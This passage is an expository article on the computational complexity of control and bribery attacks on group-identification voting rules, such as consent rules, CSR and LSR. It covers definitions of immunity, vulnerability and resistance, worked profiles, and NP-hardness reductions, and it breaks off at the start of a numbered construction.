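# Immunity to control and bribery in voting and group-selection rules

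## Choosing a group by mutual opinion, and how an outsider can interfere

A voting rule turns many people's opinions into one decision. Someone who dislikes the decision can try to change it without persuading anyone, by bringing in extra voters, keeping some away, rearranging the stages of the vote, or paying people to vote differently. Depending on the rule, planning such an attack can be easy or can require solving a very hard search problem. Some rules are immune to certain attacks, meaning those attacks never succeed, whatever the voters' opinions or the attacker's budget.

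Researchers first studied these attacks in elections and later in group identification, the task of deciding which members of a set N belong to a group, based on every member's yes-or-no opinion about every member, themselves included. The early examples concerned collective identity. If the Sikhs are to be the legal guardians of certain temples, someone has to decide who is a Sikh, and Israel cannot apply its Law of Return, under which Jews can naturalize, without deciding who is a Jew. Kasher and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Question "Who is a J?"*, treated such questions as one formal problem of combining each person's view of who belongs into a single answer. For more everyday uses, Samet and Schmeidler, in a 1998 draft of *Between Liberalism and Democracy*, mention a faculty whose members each propose a list of candidates for dean, and Erdélyi, Reger and Yang (2017), in *The Complexity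 of Bribery and Control in Group Identification*, mention the choice of a hiring committee.

In group identification, unlike an ordinary election, the voters and the candidates are the same people, so everyone also votes on themselves. The size of the group isn't set in advance either, so it may be empty or include everyone. Yang and Dimitrov (2018), in *How hard is it to control a group?*, conclude that group identification is closer to classification than to competition. For example, identifying the left-wing members of a crowd doesn't make them winners, and there are no ties to break because the number of seats isn't limited. Approval voting uses the same kind of ballot, in which each voter approves or disapproves each candidate, but the candidates with the most approvals win, so one candidate can lose because another gained support. Peer selection, where people choose some of their own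 number, is more similar. But as Erdélyi and Yang (2026) point out in *Microbribery in Group Identification*, it usually has people judge only each other, assumes that everyone wants to be chosen, and has a set number of places.

### The rules

If person a thinks person b belongs in the group, a qualifies b and φ(a,b) = 1. Otherwise, a disqualifies b and φ(a,b) = 0. The profile φ is the table of all these opinions, with n rows and n columns for n people. Row a holds a's opinions of everyone, and column b holds everyone's opinions of b. A rule takes the profile and returns the set of people who are "socially qualified", or in the group. Everyone else is "socially disqualified".

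A consent rule, written f^(s,t), has two whole numbers as its quotas and treats people according to what they think of themselves:

- Someone who qualifies themselves is in if at least s people, themselves included, qualify them, and out otherwise.
- Someone who disqualifies themselves is out if at least t people, themselves included, disqualify them, and in otherwise.

The quota s is the support a person's own "yes" needs to take effect, and t is the support their own "no" needs. Under the liberal rule, s = t = 1, so a person's own opinion meets the quota by itself and always decides their status. Higher quotas give other people more influence.

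Samet and Schmeidler wanted to describe rules between that rule and majority rule. Their example is the right to stand for high political office, which in most liberal democracies requires a fairly small group of supporters, more than the candidate alone but less than a majority. The 1998 draft uses a single quota, from 1 to n/2 + 1, for both cases. When n is odd, the highest quota gives simple majority rule. The name "consent rules" comes from the published version (Samet and Schmeidler 2003).

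Some pairs of quotas have the odd effect of letting a person into the group because they lost a supporter. Suppose a person qualifies themselves but has only s − 1 qualifications in all, one too few to get in. If they switch to disqualifying themselves, s − 2 people still qualify them and n − s + 2 disqualify them. They should still be left out, but this happens only if n − s + 2 is at least t, which is equivalent to s + t ≤ n + 2. Samet and Schmeidler include this condition in their definition. Yang and Dimitrov drop it to cover more rules. They also assume that the quotas stay the same when people join or leave, which matters a good deal when an attacker can change the number of people.

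Two further rules build the group in steps. The consensus-start-respecting rule, or CSR, starts with those whom everyone qualifies, then keeps adding anyone whom a member of the group qualifies until no one is left to add. The liberal-start-respecting rule, or LSR, grows the group in the same way but starts with those who qualify themselves. *Procedural Group Identification* (Dimitrov, Sung and Xu, 2003) named the two rules and showed which axioms single out each one. Kasher had already proposed CSR in 1993, calling the starting set the "incontrovertible core" of the group. He let the core grow because each accepted member may bring a new idea of what membership means, and he thought the final group should reflect that variety.

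The choice of starting set reflects a disagreement about whose opinions should count first. Under CSR, the group can be empty even if several people consider themselves members, because there may be nobody whom everyone considers a member. Kasher and Rubinstein's Liberal Principle rules this out. It requires that the group not be empty if anyone considers themselves a member, and that it not be the whole society if anyone considers themselves a non-member. They did not think that fairness always demands this. They wrote that some self-determination seems right for a political group, but less so for a profession.

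### One profile under four rules

Erdélyi and Yang illustrate the rules with a profile of four people. Each row below gives one person's opinions.

| | about a1 | about a2 | about a3 | about a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the liberal rule only the diagonal matters. a1 and a2 qualify themselves, a3 and a4 do not, and the group is {a1, a2}.

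Under f^(2,2), a person's opinion of themselves takes effect only if at least one other person shares it. All four people qualify a1, so a1 is in. Only a2 qualifies a2, so a2 is out. a3 disqualifies themselves, but nobody else does, and one disqualification is short of the quota of two, so a3 is in despite their own opinion. a4 also disqualifies themselves, and a1 and a2 agree, so a4 is out. The group is {a1, a3}.

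CSR starts with a1, the only person whom everyone qualifies. Then a3 joins because a1 qualifies a3, and a4 joins because a3 qualifies a4. Nobody in the group qualifies a2, so the process stops at {a1, a3, a4}. LSR starts with a1 and a2, then adds a3 and then a4, so the final group includes everyone.

The same sixteen opinions produce four different groups, depending on the rule. Only a1 is in all four, while a2, a3 and a4 are each in some of them.

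A consent rule decides a person's status from that person's column alone, a property Samet and Schmeidler call Independence. CSR and LSR lack this property. In the example, if a1 stopped qualifying a3, CSR would exclude both a3 and a4, whose only way in was through a3, even though nobody had changed their mind about a4. An attacker facing CSR or LSR can therefore cut or build a chain of approvals elsewhere in the table, rather than having to change the count for each target as under a consent rule.

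### What the attacker wants and may do

The attacker is an outsider who knows the whole profile. Erdélyi and colleagues assume that the members all vote honestly. The attacker picks a target set S. A constructive goal is to get every target into the group. A destructive goal is to get every target out, when at least one of them is in at the start. An exact goal is to have all the targets in and everyone else out. *Manipulative Attacks and Group Identification* (Junker, 2022) surveys these goals and a more general one, in which the attacker wants some people in and certain others out, and does not care about the rest.

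An outsider can interfere either through control, which changes who takes part or how the vote is organized but leaves opinions unchanged, or through bribery, which changes the opinions.

Control by adding starts from a pool of people who already have opinions about everyone. Only some of them take part at first, including all the targets, and the attacker may add up to a given number of the others. In the four-person example above, a3 got in under f^(2,2) because only a3 disqualified a3. If the pool holds a fifth person who also disqualifies a3, a destructive attacker targeting a3 can add that person, and the two disqualifications are enough to exclude a3.

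Control by deleting lets the attacker remove up to a given number of people, but never a target. Without that ban the destructive problem would be trivial, since the attacker could just delete the targets. Junker justifies the ban by saying that the attacker wants the targets judged and found unqualified. The attacker can still exclude a target indirectly by deleting someone else. Under CSR, removing a3 from the example takes away a4's only supporter, so a4 is no longer in the group.

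In control by partitioning, the attacker splits the people into two parts, and the rule selects a group from each part using only the opinions of the people in that part. The rule then selects the final group from the people chosen in this first round, using only their opinions. If U is one part, the people chosen in the first round are V = f(φ,U) ∪ f(φ,N∖U), and the final group is f(φ,V). Junker compares the first round to organizational units or electoral districts. The attacker may choose any split, so no budget limits the attack.

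Partitioning can exclude even a person whom everyone qualifies. Suppose that all four people qualify a1, but the attacker wants a1 out under f^(2,2). The attacker puts a1 alone in one part and the other three in the second. a1 now has only their own qualification, and the quota is two, so a1 is out in the first round. In the other part, a2 is out for the same reason, and a4 is out because a2 and a4 both disqualify a4. a3 survives because only a3 disqualifies a3, which is one short of the quota. The final round consists of a3 alone, so a3 survives again and the group is {a3}. The attack works because the quotas stay fixed when the group is split. In a part with one person, s + t = 4 exceeds n + 2 = 3, which violates the condition that keeps consent rules sensible.

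In bribery, each payment lets the attacker rewrite one person's entire row of the table in any way. In microbribery, each payment buys a single entry. In the simplest versions, every bribe costs the same and the budget is the number of bribes allowed. In others, each person or each opinion has its own price.

The two kinds of bribery can require different numbers of bribes for the same goal. Suppose the attacker wants to remove both a1 and a3 under f^(2,2). Removing a1 with the fewest changes means having a1 and one other person disqualify a1, which changes two entries. Removing a3 takes one more disqualification, for a total of three microbribes. A briber who buys whole rows needs only two people, a1 and a2, because a1's new row can also include the disqualification of a3. One person is not enough, because no single change to a1's column removes a1.

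Junker notes that the number of voters who would have to change their ballots to alter an election's outcome also measures the margin of victory, and so how robust an honest result is.

### Easy and hard problems

Each combination of rule, goal and means defines a yes-or-no problem: given a profile, targets and a budget, does a successful attack exist? A computer could try every option, but the options multiply quickly. Fifty people can be split into two parts in more than 500 trillion ways. Computer scientists count a problem as easy if it is solvable in polynomial time, meaning that some algorithm always answers it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. Many other problems have solutions that are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, slow to find. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the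 example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. The attack problems above belong to NP because a proposed attack can be checked by simulating it and running the rule. Researchers compare two problems with a reduction, which quickly translates every instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. A fast method for B then gives a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Reducing one known NP-hard problem to an attack problem therefore proves that the attack problem is NP-hard. A common choice in this field is exact cover by three-sets, the problem of deciding whether some of the three-element sets in a given list together contain every element exactly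 once.

A fast algorithm for any one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them, and P would equal NP. Most experts expect this to be impossible, but nobody has proved it. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%. Even if they differ, an NP-hard problem need not take exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture which implied that many of these problems do, has turned out to be false.

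### Who opened the study

*Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2011) credits Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1992) with first studying how hard it is to control an election. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick considered a constructive attacker, who wants a favourite to win. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe later added the destructive attacker, who only wants a particular candidate to lose, and Faliszewski and the two Hemaspaandras introduced bribery.

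For almost two decades after Kasher and Rubinstein, researchers studying group identification worked mainly on axioms, asking which rules are fair and which properties single them out. Yang and Dimitrov first presented their study of constructive control by adding, deleting and partitioning at a workshop in 2016. A year later Erdélyi and colleagues extended it to destructive control and to both constructive and destructive bribery. In 2020, Erdélyi and Yang and a team led by Boehmer independently published conference papers on microbribery, and their results overlapped considerably. Boehmer's team also allowed different changes to have different prices.

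## What it means for a rule to be immune

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick sorted election rules by how well they withstand constructive control, and Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, carried their vocabulary over to destructive control. They wrote about elections in which the attacker wants one particular candidate to be the only winner, or not to be. For a target set in group identification, the terms have these meanings:

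- A rule is immune to an attack if the attack can never achieve its goal when the goal is unmet at the start, whatever the profile, the targets and the budget.
- A rule is susceptible if the attack succeeds on at least one instance.
- A rule is vulnerable if it is susceptible and some polynomial-time algorithm finds a successful attack whenever there is one.
- A rule is resistant if it is susceptible and deciding whether a successful attack exists is NP-hard.

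A rule is susceptible if an attack succeeds on even one table of opinions, however contrived. Immunity therefore means that the attack fails on every possible table, which has to be proved.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues require slightly less of a vulnerable rule: an algorithm must be able to decide quickly whether an attack exists. If the algorithm also produces the attack, using as few additions or deletions as possible, they call the rule certifiably vulnerable. In the cases they studied, the vulnerable rules were also certifiably vulnerable. They first defined resistance as NP-completeness, but Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2008), in *Hybrid Elections Broaden Complexity-Theoretic Resistance to Control*, changed this to NP-hardness. Under the old definition, a rule whose control problem was harder than anything in NP, or even unsolvable by any algorithm, would not have counted as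 resistant. The change does not affect the attacks on group identification described above, since those problems are all in NP.

Yang and Dimitrov proved that consent rules are immune to constructive control by deleting people when t = 1, vulnerable when t = 2 and resistant when t is 3 or more. Deleting people never adds to anyone's support, so it can only help targets who disqualify themselves. When t = 1, their own opinion keeps them out no matter whom the attacker deletes. When t = 2, such a target gets in only if nobody else disqualifies them, so the attacker has to delete every other person who does and only needs to check the budget and the result. When t = 3, each of these targets can still get in if one other person disqualifies them, so the attacker has to choose which of the people who disqualify them to keep. One person may disqualify several targets, so the choice for one target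 can affect the others.

### The goal must be unmet at the start

Yang and Dimitrov admit an instance of a constructive problem only if at least one target is outside the group, and Erdélyi and colleagues admit an instance of a destructive problem only if at least one target is in it. Without these conditions, an attacker whose targets all had the desired status already could succeed by doing nothing, and hardly any rule would be immune to any kind of attack. Some targets may still start with the status the attacker wants, but they must also have it after the attack.

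Hemaspaandra and colleagues instead put the condition in the definition of immunity. In their problems, the attacker only has to end up with the desired result, so the answer may be yes because the result already holds. But they define a rule as immune to constructive control if the attacker can never turn a candidate who is not the unique winner into the unique winner. They therefore describe immunity and susceptibility as "directional" in the 2008 paper, and vulnerability and resistance as outcome-oriented.

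When the attacker wants some people in and others out, it is less obvious what counts as an unmet goal. Junker requires that at least one person the attacker wants in starts out of the group, and that at least one person the attacker wants out starts in it. The only exception is for attackers who only want people in or only want people out. This requirement excludes an attacker who has already met half of the goal and must protect it, for example by removing unwanted members without losing the wanted ones. *Broadening the Complexity-theoretic Analysis of Manipulative Attacks in Group Identification* (2022) covers microbribery in such "protective" instances.

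The choice of convention can decide whether a rule counts as immune. Junker lists f^(1,2) as immune to exact control by partitioning. But suppose that three people, a, b and c, each disqualify everyone, including themselves, and that the attacker wants the group to be exactly {a}. Initially, nobody is in the group. The attacker puts a in one part and b and c in the other. Alone, a has one disqualification, below the quota of two, and survives. In the other part, b and c each have two disqualifications and are eliminated. Only a enters the final round and survives again, so the attacker gets exactly {a}.

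Junker's result still stands, because b and c were out at the start and the convention excludes the case. Erdélyi and Yang use a weaker condition for their exact microbribery problem, requiring only that at least one person the attacker wants in be out at the start. If the same condition applied to partitioning, f^(1,2) would be susceptible.

### Why immune cases are easy to compute

An immune rule offers the best protection against an attack, and a vulnerable rule offers the least. The attack problem for an immune rule is still usually solvable in polynomial time, as it is for a vulnerable rule, because the problem is only to decide whether an attack can succeed, and the answer may be no. If every instance starts with the goal unmet and no attack ever succeeds, an algorithm can answer no without reading the profile.

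In some versions of the problem, such as those of Hemaspaandra and colleagues, the attacker's goal may already be met at the start. For control by adding or deleting, the algorithm therefore runs the rule once on the original participants. If the attacker already has the desired result, the answer is yes, because they can leave everything unchanged. Otherwise, immunity means the answer is no.

This method is fast only if the rule is fast to run. Under an election rule that Lewis Carroll devised in 1876, even checking whether a given candidate has won is NP-hard. Hemaspaandra and colleagues note that a rule like this could in principle be immune to an attack and still have a hard attack problem. Consent rules, CSR and LSR all run in polynomial time, so this exception does not apply to them.

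Hemaspaandra and colleagues also address how a rule can be vulnerable to constructive control but immune to destructive control, as approval voting is for some ways of partitioning the candidates. This may seem troubling because, if a rule always produces at least one winner, the destructive problem is no harder than the constructive one, apart from repeated runs. To stop candidate c from being the only winner, it is enough to make some other candidate win or tie. Anyone with a fast method for constructive control, adjusted to count ties as wins, could therefore solve the destructive problem by trying the method on each of c's rivals in turn.

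When c starts as the unique winner and the rule is immune, the fast method checks every rival, finds that none can win or tie, and correctly reports that c is safe, so there is no contradiction. If P ≠ NP, the argument does show that no rule of this kind can have a fast method for the constructive problem and an NP-hard destructive problem.

### Two definitions that can disagree

Yang and Dimitrov call a rule immune to a constructive attack if the attacker can never get any target who is outside the selected group into it. Erdélyi and colleagues call it immune if the attacker can never get all the targets into the group, so every instance of the problem is a no-instance.

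For ordinary constructive goals, the two definitions agree. At least one target is out at the start, so if the attacker can never bring in anyone who is out, they can never get every target in. Conversely, if an attack brings in some person a who was out, the same attack succeeds on the instance in which a is the only target, so the problem has a yes-instance. The same reasoning applies to destructive goals, with "in" and "out" exchanged.

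The converse depends on being able to shrink the target set to one person. An exact goal prevents this because it fixes everyone's status, so the definitions are not always equivalent. They differ when the attacker wants to get everyone into the group by partitioning.

Junker proved that if a consent rule leaves out a person a at the start, no split can put everyone in the final group. If a split did, everyone must have reached the final round, because the rule chooses the final group from the people in that round. The final round would then have the same people and the same opinions as the original decision, so a would be left out again. The same proof works for CSR, LSR and any other rule that selects the group from the people taking part and gives the same result for the same opinions.

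By the no-instances definition, then, every consent rule is immune to this attack. By Yang and Dimitrov's definition, f^(2,2) is not, as a profile of three people shows:

| | about a | about b | about c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With all three taking part, a is out because a and b both disqualify a. The other two qualify themselves and have enough support, so the group is {b, c}. The attacker can split three people in only four ways:

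| One part | Other part | Survivors of the first round | Final group |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | a, b, c | b, c | b, c |
| a | b, c | a, b, c | b, c |
| b | a, c | a, c | a, c |
| c | a, b | nobody | nobody |

Splitting off b qualifies a, because the only remaining disqualification of a is a's own, which falls short of the quota. But b, alone in the other part, has only one qualification and is eliminated. If a is split off instead, everyone survives the first round, and the final round repeats the original decision, as in Junker's proof. So no split qualifies all three people, although splitting off b does change a from disqualified to qualified.

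Junker uses the no-instances definition, under which a rule is immune if the attacker cannot reach the objective. The rule here is immune in this sense when the attacker wants everyone in the group, because that attacker must fail. However, b can still lose a place that the rule would otherwise have given them, and the split that removes b would fully succeed for an attacker who wanted the group to be exactly {a, c}. Immunity in this sense is therefore always specific to a goal and a method, and it does not imply that the method leaves the result unchanged.

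### Strategy-proofness and bribe-proofness

Economists study two similar-sounding protections that guard against the participants themselves. A rule is strategy-proof if no participant can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their opinion. Plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most first places wins, is not strategy-proof. Suppose three voters put Ann first, three put Bea first, and one ranks Cam first, Bea second and Ann last, with ties broken alphabetically. If everyone votes honestly, Ann and Bea tie, so Ann wins. If Cam's supporter votes for Bea instead, Bea wins by four votes to three, which that voter prefers.

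The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a rule always picks a single winner from the voters' rankings, and at least three candidates can win, it is strategy-proof only if one voter dictates the result. But a strategy-proof rule is not necessarily immune to control. Suppose the first voter on the register decides alone. That voter has no reason to lie, and nobody else's vote counts, so the rule is strategy-proof. But an outsider who removes the first voter hands the decision to the second, who may choose a different winner, so the rule is susceptible to control by deleting voters.

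Voters' honesty matters much less in the study of control. Hemaspaandra and colleagues point out in the 2008 paper that the model requires only that the attacker know how each person will vote, sincerely or not.

*Manipulation through Bribes* (Schummer, 2000) studies rules that choose an outcome and set payments based on how much each participant says each possible outcome is worth to them. Such a rule is bribe-proof if no participant can pay another to misreport in a way that leaves both better off.

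A second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, is strategy-proof but not bribe-proof. *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* (2015) gives the example of two bidders who are willing to pay 10 and 9 for an item. With honest bids, the first bidder wins, pays 9 and gains 1. If the first bidder instead pays the second 4 to bid zero, the first gets the item for nothing and gains 6 after paying the bribe, while the second gains 4 instead of nothing. A bidder can also pay a rival to stay away, a scheme that *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price Auctions* analyses. This resembles control by deleting a participant, except that another participant arranges the deletion.

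In group identification, by contrast, the briber is an outsider, and the model does not ask whether anyone profits from the deal.

Schummer proved that if the participants' possible valuations are varied enough, a bribe-proof rule must be constant, giving the same result whatever anyone reports. *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* contains one of the few constructions of bribe-proof rules that are not constant, for a restricted range of valuations.

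### Trivial immunity

Constant rules can also be trivially immune. The 2008 paper by Hemaspaandra and colleagues includes an election rule under which every candidate always loses, and this rule is immune to all twenty standard types of control. These types come from seven basic methods: adding or deleting candidates, adding or deleting voters, partitioning the voters, and two ways of partitioning the candidates. Each of the three partitioning methods has two versions, one in which candidates who tie for first place in a preliminary contest all advance and one in which they are all eliminated. This makes ten methods, each of which can be used for a constructive or a destructive goal. If nobody can win, a constructive attacker cannot make a candidate win, and a destructive attacker has no winner to unseat. A group-identification rule that always admits nobody, or always admits everybody, is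 also trivially immune to control.

For this reason, Hemaspaandra and colleagues looked for rules with broad resistance rather than broad immunity. They also proved that if a candidate-anonymous rule is immune to constructive control by deleting candidates, it can never have a unique winner, which makes it almost as useless as the rule that elects nobody. A rule is candidate-anonymous if renaming the candidates doesn't change which of them win.

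To prove this, suppose that such a rule does have a unique winner, c, in some election with candidate set C and k voters.

1. Copy the election, giving every candidate a new name that does not appear in C. Let D be the set of new names, and let d be the new name of c. By candidate-anonymity, d is the unique winner of the copy.
2. Combine the two elections into one with candidates C ∪ D and k voters. Each voter ranks the members of C first, in their original order, and then the members of D in the matching order.
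3. If c is not the unique winner of the combined election, let the attacker delete all of D. The original election remains, and c becomes its unique winner.
4. If c is the unique winner of the combined election, d is not. Let the attacker delete all of C. The copy remains, and d becomes its unique winner.

In either case, deleting candidates has turned someone who was not the unique winner into the unique winner. The rule is therefore susceptible, which contradicts the assumption that it is immune.

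The proof does not depend on who wins the combined election. Under plurality voting, for example, c wins it because every first place goes to a member of C, and the attacker can make d win by deleting C. But candidate-anonymity is essential. Without it, a rule could elect Ann whenever she runs and nobody otherwise. This rule is immune to constructive control by deleting candidates, because Ann already wins if she runs and deleting candidates can never make anyone else win. It also has a unique winner in every election that Ann enters.

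The theorem also depends on competition, because c and d cannot both be the only winner, whereas both can be members in group identification. The liberal rule can therefore treat all names alike, select groups of any size and still be immune to constructive control by deleting people. It would lose that immunity if the attacker wanted a to be the only member and could delete a's rivals, because if a and several others qualified themselves, the attacker could delete the others.

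## Destructive control of consent rules

With fixed quotas, a consent rule f^(s,t) is immune to destructive control by adding people exactly when t = 1, and to destructive control by deleting or partitioning people exactly when s = 1. The liberal rule, with both quotas at 1, is therefore the only consent rule immune to all three attacks.

### One fact about counting

A person's supporters are the people who qualify them, and their opponents are the people who disqualify them, counting the person's own opinion. New participants can raise the number of supporters or opponents but not lower it, and departures can lower but not raise it.

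A consent rule admits people who qualify themselves and have at least s supporters, and people who disqualify themselves but have fewer than t opponents. An attacker cannot exclude someone in the first group by adding people, because that cannot bring their supporters below s. Deleting people cannot exclude someone in the second group, because it cannot bring their opponents up to t.

If t = 1, anyone who disqualifies themselves is left out of the group, because their own "no" meets the quota. Every member therefore qualifies themselves and has at least s supporters. Both remain true after any number of arrivals, so the rule is immune to destructive control by adding individuals.

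If s = 1, a member who qualifies themselves needs no other supporter, and the attacker may not delete a target. A member who disqualifies themselves has fewer than t opponents, and deleting people cannot add any. Every target who starts in the group therefore stays in it, which proves that the rule is immune to control by deletion.

Each round of a partition attack involves a subset of the original participants. When s = 1, the argument for deletion shows that anyone selected from the full set of participants is also selected from every subset that contains them. They are therefore selected in the first round, whichever part the attacker puts them in, and again in the final round. Junker proves the immunities directly in this way, whereas Erdélyi and colleagues derive them from Yang and Dimitrov's constructive results.

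Each immunity ends once the relevant quota reaches 2. Under f^(1,2), suppose that only a disqualifies a. Then a has one opponent and is in. If the attacker adds one person who disqualifies a, a has two opponents and is out. Under f^(2,1), suppose that only a and b qualify a. If the attacker deletes b, a has one supporter left and is out. An attacker who can only partition gets the same result by putting a and b in different parts.

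Rules with higher quotas fail in the same way. The attacker needs only a target who disqualifies themselves and has exactly t − 1 opponents, or one who qualifies themselves and has exactly s supporters. The failures occur even under Samet and Schmeidler's condition that s + t be at most n + 2, since f^(1,2) and f^(2,1) both have s + t = 3 and so satisfy it for any number of participants.

### Reversing every opinion

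Constructive and destructive results for consent rules are closely related. Let −φ be the profile that changes every 1 in φ to 0 and every 0 to 1. Erdélyi and colleagues showed that

f^(s,t)(φ,N) = N ∖ f^(t,s)(−φ,N).

If everyone reverses all their opinions and the two quotas trade places, the new group consists of exactly the people who were outside the old one.

To prove it, take any person a and suppose first that a qualifies themselves in φ. Then a is in the original group exactly if a has at least s supporters. After the reversal, a disqualifies themselves and their supporters become opponents. The second quota of f^(t,s) is s, so a is now out exactly if a has at least s opponents, which is the same condition.

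Suppose instead that a disqualifies themselves in φ. Then a is out of the original group exactly if a has at least t opponents. After the reversal, a qualifies themselves, the opponents have become supporters, and the first quota is t. So a is in the new group exactly if a has at least t supporters. In both cases, a belongs to exactly one of the two groups.

In the four-person profile used earlier, f^(1,2) includes a1 and a2 because they qualify themselves, and a3 because only a3 disqualifies a3. It excludes a4, who has three opponents. After the reversal, f^(2,1) excludes a1 and a2 because they disqualify themselves, and a3 because one supporter is too few. It includes a4, who now has three supporters. The new group is therefore {a4}, the only person the original group left out.

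The proof works for any set of participants, so the equation still holds after the attacker adds or deletes people. Keeping someone out under f^(s,t) is therefore the same task as getting them in under f^(t,s) with every opinion reversed, and the same additions or deletions achieve both. Swapping s and t turns a result about one goal into a result about the other. For example, t = 1 gives immunity to destructive adding, so s = 1 gives immunity to constructive adding.

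The complete results for the two goals are:

| Attack | Destructive goal | Constructive goal |
|---|---|---|
| Adding people | Immune if t = 1; NP-complete if t ≥ 2 | Immune if s = 1; NP-complete if s ≥ 2 |
| Deleting people | Immune if s = 1; polynomial if s = 2; NP-complete if s ≥ 3 | Immune if t = 1; polynomial if t = 2; NP-complete if t ≥ 3 |
| Partitioning people | Immune if s = 1; NP-complete if s ≥ 2 | Immune if t = 1; NP-complete if t ≥ 2 |

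Each entry depends on only one quota. A rule with s = 1 and t ≥ 2 is immune to three of the six attacks, namely constructive control by adding and destructive control by deleting and by partitioning. A rule with t = 1 and s ≥ 2 is immune to the other three, which are destructive control by adding and constructive control by deleting and by partitioning. A rule with both quotas at 2 or more is immune to none of the six.

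The duality accounts for the rows on adding and deleting. Partitioning needs separate proofs, because people have to pass through two rounds.

### When the attacker has to choose

Destructive deletion is easy when s = 2 because the attacker has no choices to make, just as in constructive deletion when t = 2. If a target qualifies themselves, the attacker must delete everyone else who qualifies them. The attack is impossible if any of those people is also a target. Otherwise, an algorithm only has to check whether the budget covers the deletions and whether every target is then socially disqualified.

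The final check is needed because the deletions may have removed opponents of targets who disqualify themselves. If this leaves such a target with fewer than t opponents, the attack fails, because every deletion was necessary and deleting more people cannot add opponents.

When s = 3, each target who qualifies themselves can keep one other supporter and still be out. With a single such target who has c supporters in all, the attacker needs c − 2 deletions but must not delete too many opponents of any other target. With several such targets, the attacker must choose which supporters to leave, as in constructive deletion when t = 3.

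Suppose that there are six targets, numbered 1 to 6, and six other people, none of whom is a target. Each target qualifies themselves but no other target. Each of the other people qualifies exactly three targets, as follows:

| Society | Targets whom each of the six other people qualifies |
|---|---|
| First | 123, 456, 124, 356, 145, 236 |
| Second | 124, 235, 346, 145, 256, 136 |

In both societies, every target has four supporters, including themselves. Under f^(3,t), the attacker has to leave each target with at most one supporter besides the target, so no two of the people who remain may qualify the same target. In the first society, the attacker can keep the person who qualifies 1, 2 and 3 and the person who qualifies 4, 5 and 6, and delete the other four. In the second, any two of the six people qualify a common target, so only one can stay and the attacker needs five deletions. A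 budget of four is therefore enough only in the first society, even though the supporter counts are identical.

The same construction proves NP-hardness. The reduction is from exact cover by three-sets, restricted to instances with 3m elements and 3m triples where each element is in exactly three triples. This restricted problem is still NP-complete. Each element becomes a target who qualifies themselves, and each triple becomes a person who qualifies the three targets in it. No target qualifies another. The rule is f^(3,t), and the attacker can make at most 2m deletions.

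Each target has three supporters besides themselves and must lose at least two, so the attacker must remove at least 6m items of support. Each deletion removes three, so 2m deletions remove exactly 6m. Every target must therefore lose exactly two supporters and keep one. The m remaining supporters then correspond to m triples that together contain every element exactly once.

Conversely, if the triples contain an exact cover, the attacker can keep the people in the cover and delete the rest. The attack succeeds exactly when an exact cover exists, so a fast method for finding attacks would also solve exact cover. The quota t has no effect because every target qualifies themselves.

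For s ≥ 4, the attacker faces the same choice if each original target has s − 3 extra supporters whom the attacker cannot delete. These supporters can be additional targets who each qualify themselves and all the original targets, but whom nobody else qualifies. Each therefore has only one supporter and is out from the start. This is Yang and Dimitrov's construction for constructive deletion with the opinions reversed.

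Consent rules are either immune to destructive control by adding people or computationally hard to control this way. The attacker already has a choice when t = 2, because adding any one opponent from the pool is enough to disqualify a target who disqualifies themselves and has no other opponent. If there are 3m such targets, each person in the pool disqualifies three of them, and the attacker may add m people, the attack succeeds only if the added people form an exact cover of the targets.

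These reductions need opinions that overlap in irregular ways. Yang and Dimitrov (2023), in *Group control for consent rules with consecutive qualifications*, studied profiles in which people can be arranged in a circle so that the qualifications in every row, or in every column, of the opinion table form one unbroken stretch. This might happen if people were ordered by their politics and each qualified those with views close enough to their own. The control problems that are NP-hard in general can be solved in polynomial time on such profiles. The immunities hold for every profile, so they also hold for these. Some of the hard problems can also become manageable when the target set is small.

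### Why partitioning breaks the symmetry

Erdélyi and colleagues also apply their duality to partitioning, but the equation does not carry over from one round to the next. Only the people selected in the first round enter the final one, and after the reversal these are the people whom the rule would otherwise have left out.

A two-person example shows the difference. Suppose that a and b both disqualify a, that b qualifies b, and that the attacker wants a to be socially qualified under f^(1,2). The attacker's only real option is to put a and b in separate groups. Alone, a survives because only one person in the group disqualifies a. But b also survives, so in the final round two people again disqualify a, and a is eliminated.

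In the reversed case, a and b both qualify a, b disqualifies b, and the attacker wants to exclude a under f^(2,1). The same split leaves a alone, with only its own support, so a is eliminated in the first round. The destructive attack succeeds where the constructive one fails because the attacker only has to stop the target in one round, rather than get them through both.

The difference is largest when there is only one target. If s is at least 2 and the target qualifies themselves, the attacker can always exclude them by putting them alone in one part. If the target is in the group despite disqualifying themselves, no split can give them more opponents, so the attack always fails. The destructive problem with one target is therefore trivial. Junker credits Yang and Dimitrov with showing that the constructive problem can be NP-hard even with one target.

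Both immunities to partitioning can be proved without the duality: the counting argument above proves the destructive one, and a similar argument proves the constructive one. When t = 1, a person who is out either disqualifies themselves, which keeps them out of every round, or has too few supporters, and no subset of the participants can supply more. For the constructive goal with t ≥ 2, Yang and Dimitrov proved that the problem is NP-hard by a reduction from 3-satisfiability, the problem of choosing true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions.

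Destructive partitioning needs a separate reduction. For s = 2, one can reduce from another NP-complete problem, that of deciding whether a set of items can be divided into two classes so that no triple from a given list lies entirely within one class. Everyone in the construction qualifies themselves, so t never matters, and a person survives a round exactly if at least one other participant in it qualifies them.

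1. Create one person for each item.
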